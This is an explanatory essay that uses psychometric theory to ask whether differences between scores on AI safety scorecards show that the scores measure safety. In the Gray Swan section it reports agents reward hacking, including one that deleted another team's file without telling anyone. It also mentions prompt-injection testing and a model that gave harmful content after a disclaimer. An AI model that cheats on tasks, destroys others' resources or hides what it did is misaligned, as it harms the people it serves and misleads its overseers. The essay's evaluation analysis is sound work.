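# Whether a spread of scores is evidence that a safety rubric measures anything

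## Safety scorecards and the claim that separating systems proves them valid

A safety scorecard is a published set of scores or grades that compares AI systems, or the companies that make them, on how safely they behave. The scores come from a rubric, which consists of written items, scoring levels, weights and thresholds. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a comparison of five tests of harmful output, observes that people increasingly treat such scores as evidence when they deploy, audit or regulate AI. Defenders of a scorecard often point out that the systems on it score differently, implying that a rubric that measured nothing would not produce different scores. Psychologists and educational testers have studied how to judge such claims since the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from that work.

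Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a scorecard the AI security startup launched on December 1, 2026, shows an unusually wide spread of scores. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result, but keep the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One of the 17 benchmarks tests agents (models that act through software tools) for reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. Twenty models have a score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

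*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test scenarios, which cover 11 software environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models were between 8.0% and 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

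Chance cannot plausibly account for a gap of 62 percentage points, though it could account for some of the smaller ones, since the 4.1% score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. So a buyer learns that, in these scenarios and under Gray Swan's definition of cheating, one model took forbidden shortcuts far more often than another. That is useful, but the buyer has other tasks in mind, and a regulator is more likely to care about serious harm. Gray Swan lists the benchmark under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) extends the result in its headline to settings where the stakes are higher. The size of the gap does not support that extension. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026, cited by Faisal, might support it, because models that had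 learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That finding would be just as relevant if Gray Swan's 20 models had all scored within a few points of each other.

### From a construct to a grade

A scorecard starts from a construct, the property that its scores should reflect. Safety can't be measured directly, so somebody has to define it first. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes this process, following Hanna Wallach and colleagues. Researchers turn a broad, disputed concept into a definition exact enough to test, use that definition to design an instrument, and then take measurements with it. Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used a different definition in its own work on cheating.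 According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), it counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or on none.

The next part is the items, which in a benchmark are questions or scenarios. In a rubric for companies, an item might be whether a firm has a written policy for pausing a dangerous project. Each item needs evidence, such as logs of an agent's actions, published documents or interviews, and a scoring rule that turns the evidence into a number. Gray Swan scores each run as cheated or not. Rubrics for organisations more often use levels, say from 0 to 4, with a description of what earns each.

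The rubric's author then decides how much each item counts. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a list of weighted items, where an item's share of the score is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights (ignoring minus signs). If nine items have weight 1 and a tenth has weight 5, the tenth accounts for 5/14 of the total, or about 36%. Even experts can set these weights badly. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in rubrics written by human experts with a panel's votes on which items were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential requirements carried more of the score. The exact count deserves some caution because the panel consisted of expert personas simulated by a language model.

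The last steps combine the weighted items into a total and, often, turn the total into a rank, a level or a letter grade of the kind that some scorecards give AI companies. These steps can manufacture spread on their own. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four sub-scores for twelve models into one safety score. The paper first rescales each sub-score so that the worst model in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 100:

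rescaled score = 100 × (model's score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

On the combined score, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 100 and the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 0. But the rescaling would stretch any sub-score over the full range, even if the twelve models had differed by only half a point beforehand. The paper warns of this and offers the combined score only as a description.

### The argument from spread

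Written out in full, the argument is short:

1. If a rubric did not measure safety, the systems it rates would all get about the same score.
2. The systems get clearly different scores.
3. Therefore the rubric measures safety.

A rubric can spread scores without measuring safety, because systems differ in many ways and its scores may reflect any of those differences. The first premise, that a rubric which separates systems must measure safety, is therefore false. The conclusion does follow from the premises, and anyone can check the second premise, that the rubric separates systems, by looking at the scores.

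Hardly anyone states the argument this baldly, but parts of it are in print. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a proposal for grading benchmarks, holds that "a high-quality benchmark should effectively differentiate between models of varying capabilities". One of its measures, the Discriminability Score, is

DS = (σ / s̄) × √p

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, s̄ is their mean, and p is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02. The paper regards a value above 0.4 as good. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for safety, security and privacy, reports a figure for "benchmark quality" that combines two things: the share of model pairs that differ by more than 1%, and the stability of the ranking over three independent runs. Its safety test gets 0.954 out of 1. A maturity model for AI agents in healthcare goes further in its choice of words and claims "strong discriminant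 validity" on the ground that it separates approaches to governance, in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026).

Such figures establish little, because a worthless rubric can also score well on them. Suppose a program converts the letters of each model's name into a number between 0 and 1 and publishes the number as a safety score. If the numbers are spread evenly over that range, their mean is 0.5, their standard deviation is about 0.29, and about 96% of pairs differ by more than 0.02. The Discriminability Score is then roughly 0.57, above the threshold for a good benchmark. Under SSP-Bench's formula, about 98% of pairs differ by more than 1% and the ranking is identical in every run, so the quality figure is 0.99, higher than the real safety test's.

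A safety score can vary consistently between models and still fail to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a setup in which an auditor model probes a target model and a judge model scores the target's behaviour. The score for "bizarre behavior" looked promising because it varied mainly with the target, not with the judge or the auditor. The researchers then tested whether it separated safe models from "abliterated" ones, which had been altered to strip out their refusals. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.83 for the smallest targets, but 0.39 and 0.54 for the next two sizes, with confidence intervals that included 0.5. Another score from the same study, for "concerning" behaviour, separated the two groups almost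 perfectly at every size. With only ten cases per group, the exact values are rough, but the contrast between the two scores is large, and it could not be seen from how much the "bizarre behavior" score varied between models.

If every system scores 97%, a benchmark is no help in choosing between them, whatever it measures. This happens often. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. The sentence from *Benchmark^2* is therefore reasonable as a requirement for a useful comparison, but meeting that requirement does not show that a benchmark is valid. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, sets a stricter requirement under the similar name of "discriminative power", which is that its rubrics must give different scores to work already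 known to differ in quality.

### Reliability, validity and a confusion of names

Measurement theory has separate terms for the kinds of evidence that the argument from spread treats as the same. The hypothetical examples below show what each kind would look like for Gray Swan's cheating rate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The share of the variation in scores that returns when the same systems are scored again | A fresh round of runs gives the 20 models nearly the same rates |
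| Construct validity | The degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct | The runs that count as cheating involve real shortcuts, not misread instructions |
| Convergent evidence | Agreement between separate measures of the same construct | Models that cheat most here also cheat most in the AI Security Institute's tests |
| Discriminant evidence | Low correlation between a score and measures of other constructs | The cheating rate has little to do with a model's general coding skill |
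| Criterion validity | The degree to which scores agree with or predict an outside outcome | Firms that use the high-rate models later record more damage by agents |

Reliability rules out random noise as an explanation for spread, but it doesn't show that a rubric measures safety. The name-based rubric, for example, is perfectly reliable. Aich and colleagues repeat the standard position, which they trace to the psychologist Samuel Messick, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

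Construct validity is the hardest of the five to establish, because no single number is enough to show it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example of a benchmark that lacks it. In R-Judge, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, but a higher score need not mean better judgement about safety. The benchmark uses F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the current release, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, is right in 52.7% of its alarms, and gets an F1 of 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models in the study, all of which can tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

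Convergent evidence requires scores for the same systems on at least two tests of the same construct. Axios reports that the AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12.6% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing those two figures with Gray Swan's rates for newer models cannot show whether the tests agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) makes the comparison possible on a larger scale, with scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It first groups the benchmarks by the concept their makers set out to measure. SGBench and Aegis, for instance, both fall under "safety detection", so a model that does well on one should do well on the other.

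Discriminant evidence causes the most trouble because of its name. A rubric *discriminates between systems* if their scores differ, which can be seen from a single column of numbers. Discriminant validity requires a low correlation between at least two columns, one for the construct and one for something else. A rubric can separate systems well and still lack discriminant validity. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, two of the four sub-scores, the success rate of attacks and a quantity called uplift, correlate at 0.996 over the twelve models. Each runs from 0 to 100 after rescaling, so each separates the models as widely as a score can. Yet the two columns are nearly identical, and the paper itself notes that its total counts attack success double. The healthcare study offers the separation of governance approaches as discriminant validity, but that separation shows only that the scores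 differ.

### Validity belongs to a use

Messick argued in 1989 that evidence supports or undermines the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. The same test can support one inference and not another, so he considered it a mistake to ask, as people commonly do, whether a rubric is valid without specifying the inference. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this into a working method. The user states how the score is meant to be interpreted, lists each step from the observed performance to the decision, and looks for evidence for each step, focusing on the doubtful ones.

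On this view, the validity of Gray Swan's cheating rate depends on how it is used. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter on one use, in which a company wants to host an open-weight model itself for its staff and needs to know that the model is reasonably well aligned by default. For a first screening, a cheating rate above 50% on ordinary tasks is a good reason to consider other models, provided the company's tasks resemble the test scenarios. But the tracker's own results show that the cheating rate is not a ranking of overall safety. In its test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the two best models were Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, with break rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Both belong to a family that cheated several times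 as often as the models with the lowest cheating rates. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and public disclosure separately rather than combining them into one safety score. The difference between the cheating and prompt injection results suggests that behaviour alone may need more than one score.

Scores for organisations raise the same issue. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, says that maturity models, which place an organisation on a ladder of levels, "measure whether governance activities exist and how broadly they are adopted". An auditor checking whether a firm keeps a register of its agents can use such a score almost directly, but an insurer who wants to know whether the firm will have fewer accidents needs evidence that firms on higher levels do.

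## Where differences between scores come from

Scores are useful to such an insurer only if they carry some information about safety. How much they carry depends on why they differ. The systems may differ in safety itself. They may also differ in some other lasting way that the rubric picks up, or the scoring may have gone better for some than for others by chance. Statisticians write this as a sum of variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

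variance of scores = variance from the construct + variance from other stable properties + variance from error

Other stable properties include a model's general capability, the length of its answers and the amount of documentation its maker publishes. Aich and colleagues call the variation these properties add to scores "construct-irrelevant variance", a term from the testing field. Error includes anything that could change if someone repeated the scoring, such as the choice of rater, the wording of a prompt, chance variation between runs or the documents the rater saw.

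The sum assumes that the components are uncorrelated. If more capable models also tend to be safer, the formula needs another term for the overlap, and the safety scores alone are not enough to divide that term between capability and safety.

An AI judge can give the same text different scores on repeated runs, which is one source of error. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges score a sample of news summaries three times each. Between pairs of runs, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in 24.6% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, produced at the setting that minimises randomness, differed in 2.2%.

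A judge can give an answer the same score every time and still be wrong. Some AI judges, for example, favour an answer because of its position on the page. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 AI judges, reports that high consistency on retesting often masks severe bias of this kind. *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010) distinguishes such systematic error from random error. Random error averages out over repeated scorings, but systematic error stays in what classical test theory calls the "true score", so a true score does not necessarily measure the construct.

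### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability compares the stable part of the variance with the whole:

reliability = (construct variance + other stable variance) / total variance

Norman (2008), in *Discrimination and reliability*, gives the same formula but combines the two stable parts into the variance between subjects. Norman also points out that separating this variance from error requires at least two observations of each subject.

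The table shows three hypothetical rubrics, each with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Rubric | Construct | Other stable properties | Error | Reliability | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A reader who sees only the spread can't tell these rubrics apart. Scoring the systems again would identify rubric C but wouldn't distinguish A from B. The name-based rubric described earlier is an extreme version of B, because all of its variance comes from another stable property.

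Reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error weakens correlations by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

The observed correlation between two measures can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the correlation between their true scores cannot exceed 1. If a safety score has a reliability of 0.8 and a yearly count of incidents has a reliability of 0.5, the two can correlate at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then imply a stronger correlation, about 0.63, between the true scores. Both calculations assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same gap in a company's disclosures affects both its score and its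 incident count, the observed correlation can exceed the limit.

### Scores from coin flips

Suppose a scorecard rates 12 systems on 10 yes/no items, and the rater decides every item by tossing a fair coin. Each item has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variances of independent items add, so the total score has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of √2.5, or about 1.58 points.

On average, the best of the 12 systems scores about 7.5 out of 10 and the worst about 2.5, a range of about 5 points. That range would look respectable on a published scorecard. With 50 systems, the expected range grows to almost 7 points, because the highest and lowest scores produced by luck tend to be more extreme in a larger group.

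If the rater tosses the coins again, the expected correlation between the old and new scores is zero. With a dozen systems, though, the correlation from a single repeat would fall between −0.58 and 0.58 about 95% of the time, so a moderate correlation over so few systems is weak evidence of reliability.

Psychometrics has an index for this kind of spread. George Ferguson introduced it in 1949, and for yes/no items its formula is

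δ = (n² − Σf²) / (n² − n²/(k + 1))

where n is the number of systems, k is the number of items and f is the number of systems that share a given score. The sum runs over all possible scores, from 0 to k. Ferguson's delta is 0 if every system gets the same score and 1 if the systems are spread evenly over all the possible scores. For items with more than two levels, the number of possible scores replaces k + 1.

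*Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), a study of a physics test, gives the customary cut-off for good discrimination as a delta above 0.90. Researchers still use it. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) reports a delta of 0.98 for a new test, but notes in a footnote that critics regard delta as a property of the population tested.

The coin-flip scores can pass this cut-off. Two systems scored by ten fair coins tie 17.6% of the time, so with a large number of systems

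δ = (1 − 0.176) / (1 − 1/11) ≈ 0.91

With only 12 systems, the average delta is lower, about 0.83, and it passes 0.90 only when the scorecard has roughly 150 systems. Adding items also raises delta, to about 0.95 for 100 coin-flip items and many systems.

The Discriminability Score from *Benchmark^2* does a little better. With scores expressed as fractions of 1, it gives the fair coins about 0.29, below its threshold of 0.4. But coins weighted to come up "yes" 30% of the time get 0.43 and pass, mainly because the formula divides by the mean score.

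### The dispute over Ferguson's delta

*Questionnaire discrimination* (Hankins, 2007) made the case for reviving delta in health research. Hankins scored 14,761 people's answers to a 12-item mental health questionnaire in two ways. Using all four response options gave a delta of 0.96. Reducing each answer to 0 or 1 gave 0.73, because 54.2% of the people then had a total of zero and could no longer be told apart. This real defect was visible in delta but not in the usual index of reliability, which hardly changed (0.88 and 0.89). Hankins cautioned that a high delta means "something is being discriminated, but not necessarily the thing intended".

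Norman objected that delta doesn't distinguish real differences from error, and rearranged one of Hankins's examples to show this. Ten people had two scores each, with a reliability of 0.70 by Norman's calculation. Norman then reversed the order of one set of scores, which gave each person someone else's score from that set. Reliability fell to zero, while the deltas of the two sets stayed at 0.925 and 0.425.

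Norman also described stepping on a digital scale ten times and getting ten slightly different weights. Delta for those readings is 1, its maximum, even though they all came from one person.

Hankins's point holds if somebody has already established reliability and validity by other means. Delta can then show whether a scoring method loses distinctions. It can't help to establish validity, though researchers have used it that way. *Students' epistemologies about experimental physics* (2015) lists a delta above 0.98 in its section on the validity of an attitude survey, next to tests of whether the survey agrees with other measures. Only the other tests are evidence of validity. Delta also depends on who takes the test, as *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* notes, so a scorecard's author could raise it by changing which systems to include.

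### When a wide spread does show something

The coin-flip example also shows how a spread can be too wide for chance. If ten yes/no items have nothing in common, the standard deviation of the total cannot exceed 1.58, except through luck in a small sample. Now suppose that every pair of items correlates at 0.5, so that a system that passes one tends to pass the others. The variance becomes

2.5 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 13.75

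and the standard deviation rises to 3.71. Twelve systems scored by coin flips would have a standard deviation above 2.2 only about one time in 40, so a value of 3.71 is strong evidence that the items are related.

Cronbach's alpha, the reliability index that Hankins used, measures this relation. *Classical test theory analysis of the Dynamics Concept Inventory* gives the formula as

α = k × c / (v + (k − 1) × c)

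where k is the number of items, v is their average variance and c is the average covariance between pairs of items. In the example, v is 0.25 and c is 0.125, so alpha is 1.25/1.375, or 0.91. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as acceptable. For the coin flips, c is zero in expectation, and so is alpha.

A spread much wider than independent items could produce does show that the items share something, but alpha, which measures internal consistency, does not identify what. The items could all reflect safety or general capability, or they could be ten wordings of one requirement. Alpha would also be high if a rater who admires a company marked it up on every item, even if another rater would produce quite different scores. A high alpha therefore doesn't rule out the failure that Aich and colleagues consider most important, a rubric that is "internally consistent, interpretable, but measuring the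 wrong thing". Finding out what the items share takes other evidence, such as a known-groups test.

Alpha also has technical weaknesses. It rises with the number of items, so 100 items that correlate at only 0.1 get an alpha of 0.92, slightly higher than that of the ten items above. It also assumes that every item reflects the shared factor equally strongly. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* calls this assumption often unreasonable and therefore reports a second index, omega, which was also 0.83. Finally, a rubric author who tries to raise alpha may drop items that matter but don't correlate with the rest, a danger that Hankins mentions for questionnaires.

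### AgentStripes and the effect of missing evidence

Most scorecards publish one round of scores, so readers can only guess how large the error is. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) scored the same systems again using *AgentStripes*, a maturity model that places a released version of an AI agent on one of eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes. They found no other maturity, readiness or governance model for agents that reported how well its own level assignments agreed.

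The rubric has 40 items, which Naik and colleagues call capabilities. They include a limit on how long a run can continue and human approval before actions with real consequences. Scoring works as follows:

1. Software selects a dossier of up to 90,000 characters from the agent's documentation, configuration and code.
2. Three AI judges rate each capability from 0 to 3, or abstain if the relevant file might be missing from the dossier. The median rating counts, provided that at least two judges gave an acceptable one.
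3. The rating, divided by 3, is multiplied by a credit for the strength of the evidence. Documentation earns 0.50, ordinary code evidence 0.70 and independent testing 1.00.
4. A weighted average puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100, with weights of 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm a weakness could cause. Every 12.5 points earn a stripe.
5. Minimum requirements, called gates, can then hold the agent at a lower level. A rating below 2 on a key safety capability, for instance, limits it to one stripe, whatever its score.

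Naik and colleagues applied this to 30 public repositories of Python agents. They used only code and documentation, so the rules capped every agent at two stripes. The scores ranged from 12.0 to 55.6, with a standard deviation of 8.1. Of the 18 agents that received a definite level, 17 got one stripe and one got two. The levels of the other 12 agents remained undetermined because the judges had not seen the necessary files.

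A new panel of judges then rated all 30 agents from the same dossiers. In a separate comparison, two panels had judged 22 of the agents after a software change that also changed the dossier contents for most of them. The table shows how often the panels agreed on the level, as a count and as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Measure | Same evidence | Changed evidence |
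|---|---|---|
| Levels unchanged | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
| Kappa for levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Rank correlation between the scores | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on capabilities that both panels rated | 0.89 | 0.81 |

When the evidence changed, the levels agreed no better than chance, although the 95% confidence interval for that kappa is wide (−0.24 to 0.42). The judges still largely agreed on the capabilities that both panels rated. The levels differed because one panel could rate some capabilities that the other could not, and one such gap at a gate can change an agent's level. In the main assessment, 22 ratings needed for a gate were missing. Naik and colleagues checked all of them and found that the material was in the repository but not in the dossier.

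The reliability of a score therefore depends on what changes between the two scorings. If both scorings use the same evidence, the effect of a poor choice of files looks like a stable property of the agent. Reliability also limits how well a score can predict an outcome. If we treat the two rank correlations as rough estimates of reliability and assume the outcome has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between score and outcome can be at most about 0.66 with the same evidence and 0.57 with changed evidence.

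Missing evidence may also explain some of the spread in the original scores. The scores correlated at 0.69 with coverage, the share of capabilities that the judges could rate. Scores on just the 15 capabilities that judges could rate in nearly every repository still correlated with coverage at 0.50. Well-engineered agents may have clearer documentation, which would make coverage partly a sign of the quality the score is meant to measure. Some agents' dossiers may instead have happened to include more of the evidence judges needed. Naik and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data and call this the main threat to the score's construct validity.

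### Thresholds matter more than weights

In AgentStripes, the agents' levels depended much more on the safety gate's threshold than on the weights. Naik and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of the weights, the evidence credits and some other settings, and no combination changed the final level of more than one agent. But lowering the safety gate's minimum rating from 2 to 1 changed 13 of the 30 levels. Naik and colleagues had set the thresholds by their own judgement, without outside experts or data on harm.

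The treatment of missing evidence also affected the scores. An earlier rule ignored missing ratings at the gates and put no agents at zero stripes, 26 at one and four at two. The final rules give each agent the lowest level consistent with the evidence, which put nine at zero, 20 at one and one at two. Naik and colleagues disclose that they adopted the new rule after seeing the earlier results.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) shows how the choice of scoring rule can create or remove a gap between systems. The study tested three AI agents on 70 consulting tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, OpenAI's o3-deep-research averaged 61.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 38.5. But 15.7% of o3-deep-research's responses and 12.9% of Claude's met a strict standard for acceptance, a difference that chance could easily explain.

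Part of the larger gap comes from a rule that sets a response's whole score to zero if an expert gives it a zero on any of five rubric items. This happened to 41.4% of Claude's responses and 10.0% of o3's. The rule may be sensible for consulting work, where one invented figure can ruin a report. Asthana and colleagues call their benchmark "discriminating", citing the separation on the continuous score. One expert graded each response and another checked the grades, so we can't compare two independent gradings to estimate how much of the gap comes from the graders.

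Naik and colleagues are more cautious about their own levels. They both developed the method and ran the evaluation, used judges from one model family, and had no human raters. They advise against using the levels for public rankings or to predict incidents, because their study doesn't relate the levels to any outcome.

### Agreement between AI judges

Adding judges may not fix unreliable scores. Human raters often disagree, as ESG raters do about the same companies. AI judges can agree and still be wrong, even though their agreement makes a score more convincing. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, one rubric item required that a medical assistant's response *not* ask the user for more information. Two judges from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly identified the failure in its written explanation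 but still passed the response.

Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether a clearer rubric would bring AI judges closer to human experts. They had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. They then compared the judges' scores for news summaries with ratings from three human experts. Agreement between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (the rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

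As a control, Han and Kim rewrote an equal number of clauses that they had not selected for disagreement. This barely affected the judges' agreement with each other. Their agreement with the experts was slightly higher than after the targeted rewriting (0.516 against 0.494), but the difference could be chance. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of dialogue, the targeted rewriting had no effect that met the study's criteria.

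Han and Kim's explanation is that the editing model had no information about how the human experts read an ambiguous clause. It could get the judges to agree on one reading, but the experts might have read the clause differently. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human ratings to decide what those clauses should mean. The study's limits include that the editor was also a judge and that two of the other four judges came from the same model family. The study was also designed to detect a large enough effect of the rewriting on agreement with the experts, not to show that there was no effect.

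Judges that share errors also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated this for ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206. Their formula contains the same kind of term that widened the spread of correlated items above:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

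More accurate judges still shared errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ignoring shared errors can make a gap between two systems look more certain than it is. In one set of simulated comparisons, 28% showed a statistically significant difference only when the analysis treated every judge's vote as independent.

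Comparing a score with human ratings does not always show what the score measures. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable enough that, by Spearman's formula, noise in the ratings could not explain the near-zero correlations. The experts did no better than the AI judge at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings.

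## When separating systems does count as evidence

A buyer can use a safety test to choose between models only if their scores differ, and a gap that is large relative to the noise will probably recur if someone repeats the test. Separation is also evidence of what the test measures when other sources already show that the systems differ in safety.

### When the best models bunch together

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials science benchmark, but they are 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder one. *FrontierMat* also checks whether its problems have anything in common. For each of 177 problems, it correlates six models' scores on that problem with their scores on the rest, and 73% of the correlations are positive. Unrelated problems would give a positive correlation only about half the time.

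The earlier figure of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). Their measure compares the best model on a benchmark with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

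The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 400 items and the fifth-best scores 93%. Their method treats the 400 items as 20 and gives a saturation index of 0.93, which is very high. Using all 400 would give 0.24, which is low. When they switched to the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five classes, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

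Saturation can hide differences in safety too. On an existing leaderboard, the smallest and largest of four Gemma-3 models from Google would look almost equally safe, at 93.3% and 92.2%. On *SSP-Bench*'s newly generated prompts, the small model scored 93.8% and the large one 85.5%. In a manual review of other test conversations, the large model tended to add an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content anyway, which likely explains its lower score.

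### Selecting tests for separation

*SSP-Bench* selects items that separate models. It calculates an item's separability as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass, and gives this more weight than difficulty, novelty or diversity. On its safety test, the selected items separated 94.2% of model pairs by more than one percentage point, compared with 85.2% for items picked at random. Choosing the hardest items did almost as well, at 93.2%.

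A weakness of this method is that separability is highest when half the models pass, so an item that each model passes or fails by coin toss scores close to the maximum. The paper therefore treats validity, separation and stability as requirements that cannot replace one another. When the safety test was generated three times, the ranking largely held. Two people also checked the labels of 200 safety items, and both agreed with the automatic label in 93.5% of cases.

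Wider separation can even make a ranking worse. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares ways of choosing 100 questions from larger benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one selection separated the models more than another (1.43 against 1.30 on the paper's measure), but its ranking correlated less strongly with the full benchmark's ranking (0.733 against 1).

The 500-prompt benchmark in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) separated 87.4% of model pairs, meaning that the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap. It also had 90.8% agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on more than a million votes by people comparing models' answers. This agreement is convergent evidence that the benchmark reflects what those people prefer. A safety benchmark would need a similar comparison with some other measure of safety.

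### Spread relative to noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether spread helps developers make decisions. Developers often train small models on several collections of text, see which gives the best benchmark score, and use that one to train a large model. The researchers compared 25 collections in pairs, checking whether the small models came out in the same order as the large models trained on the same text. They called the share of pairs that matched "decision accuracy".

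It then calculated two quantities for each benchmark. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the mean. Noise is how much a single model's score varies across the last few versions saved during training, relative to the mean. Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise correlated with it at 0.79, so a wide spread helped only if the scores were also steady.

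In MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using only the 16 subtasks with the highest ratios also improved decision accuracy, by 2.6% over the whole test. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of poor questions. Of 20 subtasks with many labelling errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subtasks, so chance alone would put about seven there, which makes this weak evidence.

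Decision accuracy is a good reason to prefer one benchmark over another for choosing training data. It is not evidence of validity, because it compares a benchmark's results for small models with its results for large ones. A benchmark that rewarded long answers would have high decision accuracy if some training datasets produced long-winded models at every size.

### The known-groups test

Psychologists can learn from separation by checking whether a test separates groups they expect to differ, which is now called a known-groups test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of Thurstone and Chave's scale for attitudes towards the church, on which church members and people who didn't attend church scored differently. Attendance isn't the same as attitude, but equal scores would have "seriously challenged the test".

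Separating two groups of systems means little unless someone sorted the groups without using the rubric, because any rubric separates the systems it scored high from those it scored low. The researchers also need to predict which group will score higher, or they could explain either result afterwards. The groups should be alike in other respects. If churchgoers were older than other people, a scale that measured age would also separate the two groups.

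Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between scores and groups, since some people who skip church on Sundays still think well of it. They also show why comparing one pair of groups is not enough. On a personality scale for psychopathic tendencies, hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted, so the difference between the hunters is not enough to conclude that the scale measures carelessness.

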